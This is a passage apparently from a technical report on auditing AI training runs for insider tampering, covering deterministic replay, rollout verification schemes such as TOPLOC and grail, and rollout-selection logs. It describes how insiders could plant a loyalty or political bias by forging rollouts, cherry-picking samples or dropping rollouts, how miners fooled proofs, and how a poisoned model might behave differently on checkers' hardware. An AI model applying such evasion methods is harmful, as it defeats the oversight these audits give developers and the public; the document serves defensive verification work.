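A copy of the weights therefore isn't enough to resume training from, as Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *ReplayAudit* (2026). The effect on the replay depends on what is missing.

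| Missing from the saved state | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Running averages and update count | The first update moves each weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient |
| Update count only | The first update is about 2.2 times too large |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | Updates are too large or too small, and the run may repeat its warm-up |
| Random-number state | Dropout switches off different parts of the network |
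| Place in the data | The run repeats or skips examples |

The figure of 2.2 assumes the β values above and averages that have settled. If the count resets to zero, the next update has *t* = 1, so the software divides *m* by 0.1 and *v* by 0.05. The step is then 10/√20, or about 2.2, times its proper size.

Zhou and colleagues report that at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, a clash between two variable names set the update count to zero when a run resumed from a checkpoint, and the run diverged at once. Engineers needed three days to find the cause. Anyone re-running the training who made the same mistake would see a mismatch on the first update and might suspect the original trainers of tampering.

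The saved place in the data can be more than a single number. For OPEN-1B, a language model built so that outsiders could check its training, the record includes how many documents the run had used from each source, how often it had gone through each source, and any leftover text that hadn't yet filled a training window. Without the leftover text, every later window would start at the wrong token. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each restart went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the developers tested their records by comparing the repeated steps with the earlier hashes.

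Reinforcement-learning updates need a few more inputs. If the re-runners take the rollouts and scores from the log, what remains is again to compute gradients and apply the optimiser. But the ratio ρ also depends on each rollout's probability under the weights that produced it, and recomputing that probability with slightly different software changes the ratio and therefore the update. The re-runners should use the original run's value, and put the rollouts into the same batches in the same order.

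### Exact replay at ByteDance

ByteDance provides the best evidence that a company can replay large training runs exactly. Its engineers and their university colleagues presented two systems at OSDI, a conference on operating systems, in July 2026. Both are meant to find accidental faults. The engineers who replay a run have no reason to distrust the people who trained the model, so neither system has been tested against an insider who wants to hide something.

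Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to find GPUs that give wrong answers without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. The usual hardware tests missed more than 60% of these GPUs, since many of the GPUs fail only on particular operations and numbers. SDCHunter therefore repeats the training that went wrong, giving the same examples to each half of the cluster. If every chip is healthy, the two halves should produce the same bits. Comparing hashes of the values that pass between groups of chips shows which group is at fault, usually after fewer than 100 steps. Training then continues without the suspect machines, while a second replay compares the suspect group with a healthy one layer by layer to find the bad GPU. ByteDance has used SDCHunter to diagnose 40 incidents.

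All of this depends on healthy chips producing the same results from the same computation. The engineers fixed the random seeds, stopped libraries from choosing kernels by speed, and rewrote kernels whose results depended on timing. They also kept the communication pattern fixed even when the network changed. These settings stay on during ordinary training so that a replay does the same arithmetic as the original. Re-runners also need the original trainers to have used these settings. Otherwise, nobody can recover the order of the additions afterwards, and an exact replay may be impossible.

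Even with perfect software, defective hardware would still cause some mismatches. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed on every replay, and others as rarely as once in 100 million. If the original run used a GPU that rarely fails, its weights could contain an error that no replay on healthy GPUs would reproduce.

OpGuard, the other ByteDance system, compares two runs at each of the model's main operations, such as attention or normalisation, and reports the first one where they differ. ByteDance uses it for both pretraining and post-training, including reinforcement learning, on jobs using up to 512 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). It has helped diagnose 20 production failures. In the case of the faulty kernel, engineers spent five days on repeated experiments and estimate that OpGuard would have taken 15 minutes.

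Re-runners would benefit from the same kind of tool. A mismatch between final hashes shows only that the two runs differ, but finding the first operation that differs might lead them to an altered batch, a buggy kernel or an edited checkpoint.

Re-runners shouldn't rely on OpGuard's fingerprint, though. To save time, it combines all the bits of a tensor (a large array of numbers) into a 32-bit value using XOR, an operation in which identical changes cancel in pairs. The fingerprint stays the same if somebody flips the same bit in two numbers or swaps two rows. Zhou and colleagues accept this weakness because accidental faults almost never cancel, but an insider who knew the method could choose changes that do. Re-runners could use a fast fingerprint to search for differences, but they need a cryptographic hash to conclude that there are none.

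### Repeating an update on different hardware

ByteDance's methods make training deterministic, meaning it gives the same result each time on the same hardware and software. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which also requires bit-identical results on different hardware.

Different chips can also produce different results from the same calculation. Many can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the chip rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01, but if it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, whereas NVIDIA's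 keep them by default.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an early solution. It was meant to let a customer have an auditor with a different type of GPU check a training company's work. The company and the auditor both trained with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, so that most differences between their results would be in the digits that rounding removed.

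Rounding alone wasn't enough, because some values lie almost exactly halfway between the two numbers they could round to. In the paper's example, the 32-bit numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 add up to about 23.3828, which is almost halfway between the nearest 16-bit numbers, 23.375 and 23.390625. Adding the three numbers in a different order is enough to change which one the sum rounds to. The training company therefore logged which way it had rounded these borderline values, and the auditor copied those decisions.

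With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody could predict which ones, so the log had to cover far more values. It took up around 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model and the largest model Srivastava and colleagues tried. They left training across many chips to future work. The log also gave a dishonest trainer a little freedom to choose between roundings, although they argue that this wouldn't be enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice.

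OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026, does not use a rounding log. Gensyn pretrained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The training software adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip, always rounds between multiplying and adding, and always replaces the numbers closest to zero with zero. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so these numbers don't depend on how the work is divided. It also divides one fixed sequence of training-data windows among however many GPUs there are.

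As a result, anyone can replay any step of the pretraining on a single device, such as a consumer GPU or an Apple computer. The device works through the 48 GPUs' shares one at a time, adds up the gradients in the order that the cluster used, and updates the weights. Gensyn published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth, so that many volunteers can each check a small part. Supervised fine-tuning involves the same kinds of computation, so the approach should work there too, but Gensyn demonstrated it only for pretraining. Microsoft's *RepDL*, an open-source library, is also designed to produce identical training results on different platforms by controlling rounding and the order of operations.

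If weight updates repeated exactly across different types of chip, an outside body could check a developer's updates without buying a matching cluster. Replaying them on a different type of chip would also protect against a fault or deliberate flaw in the developer's type, which a replay on the same type might repeat.

### What exactness costs

The published slowdowns range from almost nothing to a factor of twelve, mainly because they buy different things and use different baselines.

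| Work | Where results match | Slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Same hardware | Less than 0.01% | ByteDance's own training without the deterministic settings |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor | Training small models without the rounding log |
| Donaghy and colleagues, 8-bit | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 6.8 times on 8 GPUs, 5.2 times on 48 | Standard PyTorch software with 16-bit numbers |
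| Donaghy and colleagues, 16-bit | As above | 12.2 times on 8 GPUs, 8.8 times on 48 | Standard PyTorch software with 16-bit numbers |

Gensyn's headline figure of about five times understates how much reproducibility slows training. OPEN-1B did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster, while the standard software it was compared with used 16-bit numbers. When both use 16 bits, the slowdown is 12.2 times on one machine with 8 GPUs. On six machines it is 8.8 times, going by the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report. The gap narrows because the slow network between the machines reduces the standard software's speed by a larger fraction.

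These comparisons also leave out hashing. In the real run, Gensyn computed a hash of the training state at every step, which reduced the speed on six machines from about 217,000 tokens per second to 169,000. The standard software processed 1,136,000 tokens per second, so it was 6.7 times as fast as the real run. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of the slowdown from hashing by moving that work onto the GPUs.

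ByteDance's figure comes from production training, after its engineers had written deterministic versions of the troublesome kernels. A developer that only switches on the settings in its existing software could well lose more speed. DeepSeek also wrote its own deterministic kernels, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead as minimal.

Comparing two runs in detail slows training further. SDCHunter slows it by less than 4% while looking for a fault. OpGuard adds 25% to 45% to the running time in its usual mode and 80% to 95% when it checks every operation. Whoever re-runs the training could check every operation only in the stretch where a mismatch first appears.

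A developer checking its own model should settle for determinism rather than reproducibility if it has enough matching GPUs. The original run has to use the same arithmetic as the replay, so any slowdown affects both. In the earlier example, post-training used 20 of the 100 units of compute that went into the model. A slowdown of 0.01% is negligible. With a 5.2-times slowdown, the original post-training would take 104 units, more than all of training took before, and a full replay would take another 104.

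Xia and colleagues mention Hawkeye, which exactly reproduces the results of NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on a CPU. If someone extended this to every operation in training, checkers could eventually use different hardware while the original run went at full speed, and only the checkers would need slower software.

### Keeping the software from changing

The main objection to exact replay is that the training framework, mathematical libraries, compiler, communication software, custom kernels and data pipeline must all behave identically. If any one of them doesn't, the replay won't match the original. Developers update these components all the time, and some belong to chip makers, so the developer can't rewrite them.

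Zhou and colleagues share part of this worry. They call determinism across the whole stack fragile and warn that a single library upgrade can break it. Their own cases support this. The kernel that corrupted the thousand-GPU run was part of PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, and had contained the bug for seven years. The bug reappeared in a later run, at a different step. An honest developer could easily have such a kernel without knowing it.

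*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also measured the effects of upgrades, though only for running a finished model. Outputs matched in every bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same. Minor firmware differences had no effect, but major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

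Companies already make their computations repeat exactly in production, partly because it helps with debugging. ByteDance's debugging time fell by 70% once its engineers could repeat a failure exactly. DeepSeek built its kernels to give bit-identical results in pretraining, post-training and ordinary use. Google's PaLM, an older language model with up to 540 billion parameters, could resume from any checkpoint with identical results, according to Zhou and colleagues. A developer that has made training deterministic for debugging has already done much of the work that a tampering check would need.

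The software can change after the original run, as long as the re-runners have an archived copy of what that run used and GPUs of the same type. If the original trainers upgraded a library halfway through, the re-runners can make the same change at the same step. ByteDance's engineers found exact matches easier to get than they had expected. With some care, they could match runs several code changes apart, and even runs on different training frameworks, provided the mathematics was the same.

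This reply is convincing for a replay soon after training on the same kind of cluster, but weaker for one a few years later, when the GPUs may be gone. The replays so far have also been short. SDCHunter usually repeats fewer than 100 steps, and Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps in total on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, training only a small set of added weights. A frontier developer should not assume that a full post-training run will replay exactly just because its parts are supposed to be deterministic. It could check by having the re-runners repeat a few steps on other machines every day during the original run. If an upgrade breaks the match, they will then know within a day, instead of finding out months later and having to work out whether somebody tampered with the model.

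Using the same software makes the two teams less independent, because training code altered by an insider would affect both runs in the same way. The re-runners should therefore review the source code and build the software from it themselves, using the same compiler and library versions. If the archived program reproduces the original weights but their build doesn't, they should first investigate how the two programs differ.

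## Checking the text the model sampled during training

Replaying the weight updates cannot expose a false rollout in the log, just as it cannot expose a false score, so the re-runners also need a way to verify that the model produced the logged text.

Auditors can regenerate a rollout and see whether the same tokens come out, or they can keep the logged rollout and run the recorded weights over it once to test whether those weights plausibly produced it. Regeneration is the stronger check, but it takes more compute, and it can reproduce the tokens exactly only if the original trainers set up their sampling to be reproducible.

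The best public figure for the difference in compute comes from *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on rollouts from volunteers' computers around the world. It reports a ratio of training to inference compute of about 1:4, or 1:4.5 in the detailed results. Replaying only the updates would therefore save about 80% of the compute (82% at the higher ratio). If all 20 units of post-training compute in the earlier example were reinforcement learning, the updates would take 4 units and the sampling 16.

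Testing the logged rollouts adds back some of that compute. A model can process a finished text faster than it can generate one, because it handles all the tokens at once instead of one after another. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed-up at three to five times. Measured in chip time, testing every rollout would take 3 to 5 units of compute, for a total of 7 to 9 instead of 20. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference to take a larger share of the compute as models reason for longer, so the saving should grow.

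### Seeds and batches

To pick a token at random, most software for running language models uses the Gumbel-max method. The model gives every possible token *i* a score ℓ_i, called a logit. The software draws a random number g_i for each token, multiplies it by the temperature *T* (a setting for how varied the output should be), and picks the token with the highest

ℓ_i + T × g_i

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the logits for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. Adding the random numbers 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 gives totals of 2.1, 2.4 and 0.6, so the software picks "no", which has the highest total. The random numbers depend only on the seed, so the same seed and the same logits always give the same token.

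The logits are harder to reproduce. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that each GPU core can add up the numbers for its own request if there are enough requests to keep the cores busy. Otherwise, the kernel splits one request's sum across several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Repeating a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on identical data gave identical bits, but multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying the same row in a batch of 2,048.

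A re-runner who sends the original prompt and seed to a server with a different load may therefore get different logits. Usually the difference is too small to change the token; in the example, rounding would have to move a total by 0.3 to do so. But a long rollout has thousands of tokens, and for some of them the top candidates are nearly tied. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers.

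The remedy is batch invariance, the property that a model's output for one request does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. Batch-invariant kernels add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The server must also choose the same kernels each time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that serving software often selects a kernel according to the batch size, so even batch-invariant kernels can give results that vary with the load. With the standard settings of SGLang, a widely used serving program, changing only the load changed the text of a 30-billion-parameter model's answers to 790 of 1,319 mathematics problems. A comparison of tokens would have failed on more than half of the problems, although the final answer changed on only 33.

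### verl's full-determinism mode

verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, has a setting intended to make two runs match exactly. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe five layers, all of which a developer has to switch on:

1. In PyTorch, verl seeds every random-number generator, asks for deterministic kernels and stops one library from choosing kernels by speed. Some operations have no deterministic version, and for these the software prints a warning and carries on.
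2. verl passes the settings to every process before it starts. One of them fixes Python's hash function, which can otherwise put the same items in a different order on each run.
3. For sampling, verl turns on batch invariance in vLLM, another widely used serving program, and resets the random-number generator to a known seed for every request.
4. Each rollout gets a fixed priority and an identifier derived from it. When several copies of the model are equally free, verl uses the identifier to choose one, so timing no longer breaks the tie.
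5. The reward model processes one request at a time, since its interface in vLLM does not support batch invariance.

The fourth layer matters because verl's seed is a base number plus the number of the copy that handles the request. If a request went to a different copy, it would get a different seed and produce a different rollout. Taken literally, that rule also gives every request to the same copy the same seed, so two attempts at the same prompt could be identical, and the model would learn nothing from them. Computing the seed from the training step and the rollout's number would avoid both problems and let the re-runners regenerate any rollout without working out which copy produced it.

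According to Hu and colleagues, full determinism typically reduces throughput by 10% to 30%, and can reduce it much further if the run includes a reward model. At the typical rates, post-training that took 20 units would take 22 to 29, not including any checking. They advise developers to use full determinism for debugging, regression tests and research, and to leave it off in production. But re-runners need it on in production, because they can regenerate rollouts exactly only if the production run was deterministic.

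There is also little evidence that the mode works for this purpose. The documentation's end-to-end test compares the reward curves of two five-step runs of a half-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. Two runs can have the same reward curve but different weights, so anyone re-running the training should compare hashes of the weights. They should also treat any warning about a non-deterministic operation as an error. The mode covers only single-turn rollouts, which excludes agents that use tools.

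### Exact results on larger models

Other projects have got further, and the cost has fallen quickly.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports two reinforcement-learning runs of Qwen3-8B with identical curves. The engineers combined SGLang's deterministic mode with slime, a training framework. They first confirmed that repeated runs produced the same responses and losses in the early steps, then made the weight updates deterministic too. This is the closest published result to what re-runners would do, although the model is small and the same engineers did both runs.

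Two runs can match even if the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities. Developers usually use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the weights, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Xin and colleagues found that with standard software only 1.0% to 47.7% of the tokens had identical probabilities in both. Developers have a reason to remove this gap even if they aren't checking for tampering, because it affects the ratio ρ in the update and can ruin training. In one of the tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500 with standard software, while a run with matching probabilities remained stable and reached 0.843.

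vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* shows how. Engineers audited every kernel that the model uses to compute probabilities and made TorchTitan, the training program, use the same ones as vLLM. On Qwen3 1.7B, the probabilities then matched in every bit, and the model learned faster and reached a higher reward. But training took 2.4 times as long, and the two programs took turns on a single machine, which is not how large runs work.

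Re-runners may also have fewer GPUs than the original trainers. A model that is too large for one GPU is often split by tensor parallelism, in which each GPU multiplies part of a matrix and the GPUs then add their partial results. Using four GPUs instead of eight changes how the sum is grouped. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, kept the grouping fixed by always adding the parts in the same tree. With eight parts, the order is ((1+2)+(3+4))+((5+6)+(7+8)). Two GPUs can each compute one half, and four can each compute one pair, without changing any addition. They tested Qwen3-8B in 12 set-ups, using four different numbers of GPUs with three batch sizes each. On one set of competition problems, ordinary software gave 12 different outputs for each prompt. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced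 this to about 8, and adding the fixed tree reduced it to 1.

Xin and colleagues have the newest result and tested the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B. They kept the software's fast kernels and fixed only the few values through which the batch can affect which kernel runs. They then sampled 512 rollouts from each of three models, including that one, and regenerated all of them bit for bit in different batches.

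| Work | What matched exactly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Reward curves of two runs | Throughput 10% to 30% lower, without a reward model |
| LMSYS | Two training runs of Qwen3-8B | Generation 34% slower on average |
| vLLM | Sampler and trainer probabilities, Qwen3 1.7B | Training 2.4 times slower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs with different numbers of GPUs, models up to 32B | Generation 22% to 63% slower on Qwen3-8B |
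| Xin and colleagues | Regenerated rollouts, models up to 70B | Throughput 8% to 16% lower |

These results weaken the case for leaving determinism off in production. DeepSeek's production kernels are batch-invariant as well as deterministic, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that using two kernels for generation made the overhead negligible. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, but the tested models include DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss.

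The matches are fragile, however. Xin and colleagues' matches hold only for one model, one set-up and one set of fixed values, so the log has to include those values. They also found that seeded rollouts in SGLang's deterministic mode changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method. A developer who tested the model on the same servers during training could therefore break the match by accident.

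If the original trainers did not use batch-invariant sampling, they may still be able to record the batches. *ScaleRLT* (2026) recomputed token probabilities exactly in all 167 tests by using the recorded batch, step schedule and kernel. It never got an exact match when it used a different kernel, or when it ran a request alone that had originally shared a batch. The tests used at most eight requests per batch, far fewer than a busy server handles. Another approach is to generate text quickly and then correct it. *LLM-42* (2026) re-checks tokens with a fixed order of addition and rolls back when one differs. *MarginGate* (2026) re-checks only the steps where the most probable tokens are nearly tied, which were 18.56% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B. However, it works only when the model always picks the most probable token, which is not how reinforcement learning samples.

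The result is easier to judge if the re-run reproduces the original text exactly. Otherwise, the re-runners have to decide how much difference is normal. *EigenAI* (2026) argues that, for paid AI services, even an unexplained difference of one bit prevents a checker from telling honest disagreement from dishonesty.

### TOPLOC

People who rent computing power from strangers have the same problem in a harder form, because the strangers use many kinds of GPU. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for them that tolerates rounding differences. The test uses the model's last hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) that the model computes just before scoring possible next tokens. Rounding errors disturb small entries most, so the test uses only the largest.

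1. After every 32 new tokens, the computer generating the text finds the 128 largest entries in the hidden state, ignoring their signs.
2. It fits a polynomial through these 128 points, treating each entry's position as x and its value as y, and saves the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full hidden states of 32 tokens.
3. The verifier runs the claimed model over the whole text in one pass, finds its own 128 largest entries, and uses the polynomial to look up the recorded values at those positions.
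4. The verifier compares each pair. Chips store a number much as scientific notation does, with an exponent for its size and a mantissa for its digits. The verifier rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it also rejects if the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average, or if the median difference is more than 8.

Those limits are for the 16-bit format that Ong and colleagues mainly tested. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Using a different model caused at least 125, and a hidden instruction in the prompt to praise tacos caused at least 67. The gap is wide enough that they had no false positives or false negatives.

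Jaghouar and colleagues used TOPLOC in the INTELLECT-2 run. The proofs slowed generation by about 1%, and checking a random subset of each submission usually took less than a minute.

For re-runners, TOPLOC has two serious weaknesses. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than a different model. An insider who sampled rollouts from a lightly altered copy of the model might therefore pass. TOPLOC also cannot show how the tokens were chosen. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this kind of fingerprint shows that a text and its hidden states are consistent, which somebody can achieve by writing any text and running the correct model over it. This gains little for an outsider who wants to save money, because it still requires running the full model. But an insider who wants to plant a loyalty in the model could write a rollout by hand, record a valid proof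 for it, and put both in the log.

### The grail proof, and why it was not enough

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system that ran into this weakness in practice. The system trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using rollouts from paid strangers, called miners. Miners who submitted more rollouts earned disproportionately more, so they had a strong incentive to skip required work.

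The grail proof takes the 32 largest entries in the hidden state for a token and sorts each into one of 16 size classes per sign, which gives whole numbers from −15 to 15. The classes are logarithmic, so a small rounding error rarely changes an entry's class. The miner then multiplies each number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and adds up the products. With three entries instead of 32, the numbers 12, −9 and 4 and the coefficients 50, −20 and 30 would give 600 + 180 + 120 = 900. If rounding on the validator's GPU turned the 4 into a 5, the validator would get 930.

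The miner sends this sum, which takes 4 bytes per token, half as much as TOPLOC. The validator recomputes it at 16 positions and accepts a difference of up to 50 for the earliest tokens and somewhat more for later ones, where rounding errors have built up. Templar Research calculates that with a tolerance of 100, only 201 of the 121,921 possible sums would pass at each position, so a random guess has a 0.16% chance. Always guessing zero would raise that chance to at least 1%, because positive and negative products tend to cancel, but passing at all 16 positions would still be practically impossible.

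Miners found other ways to cheat. Some generated the text with a smaller model and then ran the correct model over it to produce valid hidden states. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to insert the solution, so the model didn't need to reason and the answers became much shorter. Both methods passed the proof's check because the hidden states did come from the correct model.

Templar Research therefore added a test of token probabilities. The validator calculates the probability that the correct model assigns to each token in the rollout, then checks the 10th percentile and sometimes the median. If a smaller model wrote the text, or somebody edited it, the rollout tends to contain more tokens to which the correct model assigns a very low probability. The validator checks the opening separately, because an edit there affects too few tokens to show up in the percentiles for the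 whole rollout. Honest rollouts sometimes fail, so the validator penalises a miner only when a large fraction of their sampled rollouts fail. INTELLECT-2 has a similar check, and also requires that the token ending a rollout had a probability above 0.1, so that nobody can cut a rollout short to save work.

The edited openings are the closest real case to what an insider might do. But the miners' edits were crude, and a more careful insider could easily pass a test of token probabilities. They could sample the model a thousand times, choose the answer that best served their purpose, and log it as the only attempt, with every token as probable as in an honest rollout.

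### Checking tokens against the seed

Knowing the seed closes most of that loophole. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, runs the model over the logged text once, generates the random numbers from the recorded seed, and computes which token the software should have picked at each position. If the log has a different token, the score is the difference between the two tokens' totals. In the earlier example, "no" had a total of 2.4 and "yes" had 2.1, so the score is 0 if the log has "no" and 0.3 if it has "yes". "Maybe" would score 1.8, which rounding could hardly explain.

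In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, even though the verifier had not reproduced the original batches. Where the tokens differed, usually only two or three were plausible. A few hundred tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a model compressed to 4-bit weights, and subtler changes took a few thousand. The method was weakest when it had to tolerate several types of GPU. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it then missed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it detected this reliably when the verifier's hardware and software matched the original. Someone re-running the training inside the same company can usually match both.

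Karvonen and colleagues looked for faults that affect a whole service, so they averaged scores over many tokens. Such an average would hide a tampered sentence in one rollout, so re-runners should also list the highest individual scores and read any rollout that has several large ones close together. They also need a rule that fixes each seed in advance. Otherwise, an insider could sample a thousand answers, choose one and log its seed, and every token would match.

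Random auditing can also miss rare tampering. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calculates that if a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a test catches only 1% of false answers, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider. By the same formula, catching an insider who tampered with one rollout in 10,000 would take about 3 million audits. Re-runners who fear a few altered rollouts therefore have to test nearly every rollout, which is practical only because a single pass over the text is fast.

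Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace some of this testing. For a 13-billion-parameter model, Ong and colleagues estimate that an older system would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to check it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial services, and its proofs cover the random choice of tokens but not backdoors in the model. It also cites an attack in which a poisoned model turns harmless rounding differences into different answers. Such a model could behave well on the checkers' hardware and badly elsewhere, which is another reason to run the checks on the original configuration.

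A developer who can get batch-invariant sampling with the overhead that Xin and colleagues report should use it for the original run. The re-runners can then test every logged rollout against its seed and fully regenerate a sample of them. If the original run did not use it, the seed test is the better choice for every rollout, because exact regeneration would fail on too many honest rollouts for a failure to be good evidence of tampering. If nobody recorded the seeds, only the hidden-state and probability tests remain, and a careful insider could evade both.

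### When the weights change during sampling

We have assumed so far that each rollout comes from one known set of weights. Large runs are usually asynchronous, which means that some GPUs generate rollouts while others update the weights. This avoids idle time, but by the time the trainer uses a rollout, the weights that generated it are out of date. In INTELLECT-2 those weights were at least two steps old, partly because sending new weights to all the machines generating rollouts took 14 minutes on average. In grail they were up to eight steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four steps did not slow learning in a smaller model.

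The log must therefore record which weights produced each rollout. If this record is missing, the forward-pass tests probably can't recover it, since the weights from neighbouring steps are nearly identical and TOPLOC is poor at detecting slight changes. The re-runners don't need a saved checkpoint for every step, because a replay recreates the weights one step at a time. They can test each rollout when the replay reaches the weights that produced it.

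The trainer may also deviate from the textbook formula for the ratio ρ, and a replay has to deviate in the same way. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer computed each rollout's old probability from the weights at the start of the update instead of the weights that produced the rollout. It did not use vLLM's probabilities because they were numerically unstable.

Some rollouts start under one set of weights and finish under another, as DeepSeek's do when the software interrupts them to make an update. The log must then record the position of every switch and whether the software kept the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, or recomputed it with the new weights. If the software keeps the cache, the new weights work with results from the old ones, so every later token gets different logits than it would after recomputing. Even if the weights hadn't changed, recomputing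 could alter the rounding, because ordinary software groups additions differently when it reads text than when it generates it, as Xin and colleagues found. No published test appears to cover regeneration across a change of weights.

According to *QaRL* (2026), developers often save time by generating rollouts at lower numerical precision than they use for training. The re-runners have to test the rollouts with the low-precision version of the model, or genuine rollouts will look suspicious.

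### Expert routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through a different network, which can change the output much more than rounding normally does.

Developers already record the router's choices because training can collapse when the sampler and trainer use different experts for the same token. In the example in *Miles v0.1* (2026), the sampler sends a token to experts 2 and 7, but small numerical differences could lead the trainer to choose others and adjust experts that had no part in producing the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes the remedy, called rollout routing replay. The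 sampler saves its choice of experts for each token, and the trainer uses the same experts while still computing how much weight to give each. Miles stores these choices alongside the tokens and their probabilities, including for conversations with several turns. *T1* (2026) does the same for an agent that works in a computer terminal.

This already gives re-runners part of the log they need. They must know which version of the method the trainers used, because *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also describes one in which the training software determines the experts itself, using the older weights. An insider could also alter the saved choices, and so change which parts of the model an update affects. When the re-runners run the model over a rollout, they should compare its routing with the log. A few choices will differ where experts' scores were nearly tied, but a difference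 where the scores were far apart needs an explanation.

### Rollouts that training never used

An insider can influence training without altering any text or scores, by choosing which rollouts to use. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question about a politician. Four praise the politician and four are critical. The scorer grades them without regard to the politics, giving two answers of each kind a 1 and the rest a 0. If the trainer uses all eight, two answers on each side have an advantage of +1 and two on each side have −1, so the update favours neither side.

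Suppose the insider drops four of the rollouts, keeping the two good answers that praise the politician and the two bad ones that are critical. The advantages are +1 for both answers with praise and −1 for both critical ones, so the update now teaches the model to praise the politician. All four remaining rollouts would pass every test described above, because the model did write them and their scores are correct.

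Honest trainers also discard many rollouts, which makes an insider's discards harder to notice. In INTELLECT-2, the trainers dropped every group whose rollouts all had the same score, since their advantages are zero, and kept sampling until they had a full batch. The grail network produced three to four times as many rollouts as its trainer could use. The trainer ranked the groups by a formula that combined reward per token with the spread of advantages, and kept only the top fraction. Asynchronous runs may also discard rollouts that are too old.

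The log must therefore include every rollout that the model started, with its prompt, seed and score, and the reason if the trainers did not use it. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that developers typically discard even the rollouts used for training after the update, so most would have to start keeping them. The re-runners can then apply the written selection rule to the full list and check that it picks the rollouts the trainers used. If the seeds follow a fixed numbering, a gap reveals a missing rollout, which the re-runners can regenerate and read if the sampling is batch-invariant.

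Rollouts that the log lists as timed out or lost in a crash are harder to check, because no rule based on content determines which rollouts are lost. The re-runners can regenerate the lost rollouts and compare them with the ones the trainers kept. If the lost rollouts are mostly critical of one politician, a technical fault probably isn't the reason they are missing.

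## Checking reward-model scores and human preference labels

Even if the model generated every rollout in the log, what it learned from them depended on their scores. Re-runners can recompute most scores by running the scorer again. If the scorer is a reward model, they also need to know whether it is sound, which depends partly on the human preference labels used to train it. People produced those labels by comparing pairs of answers. Re-runners can't recompute these human judgments, so they have to check the labels in other ways.

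### What one changed score does

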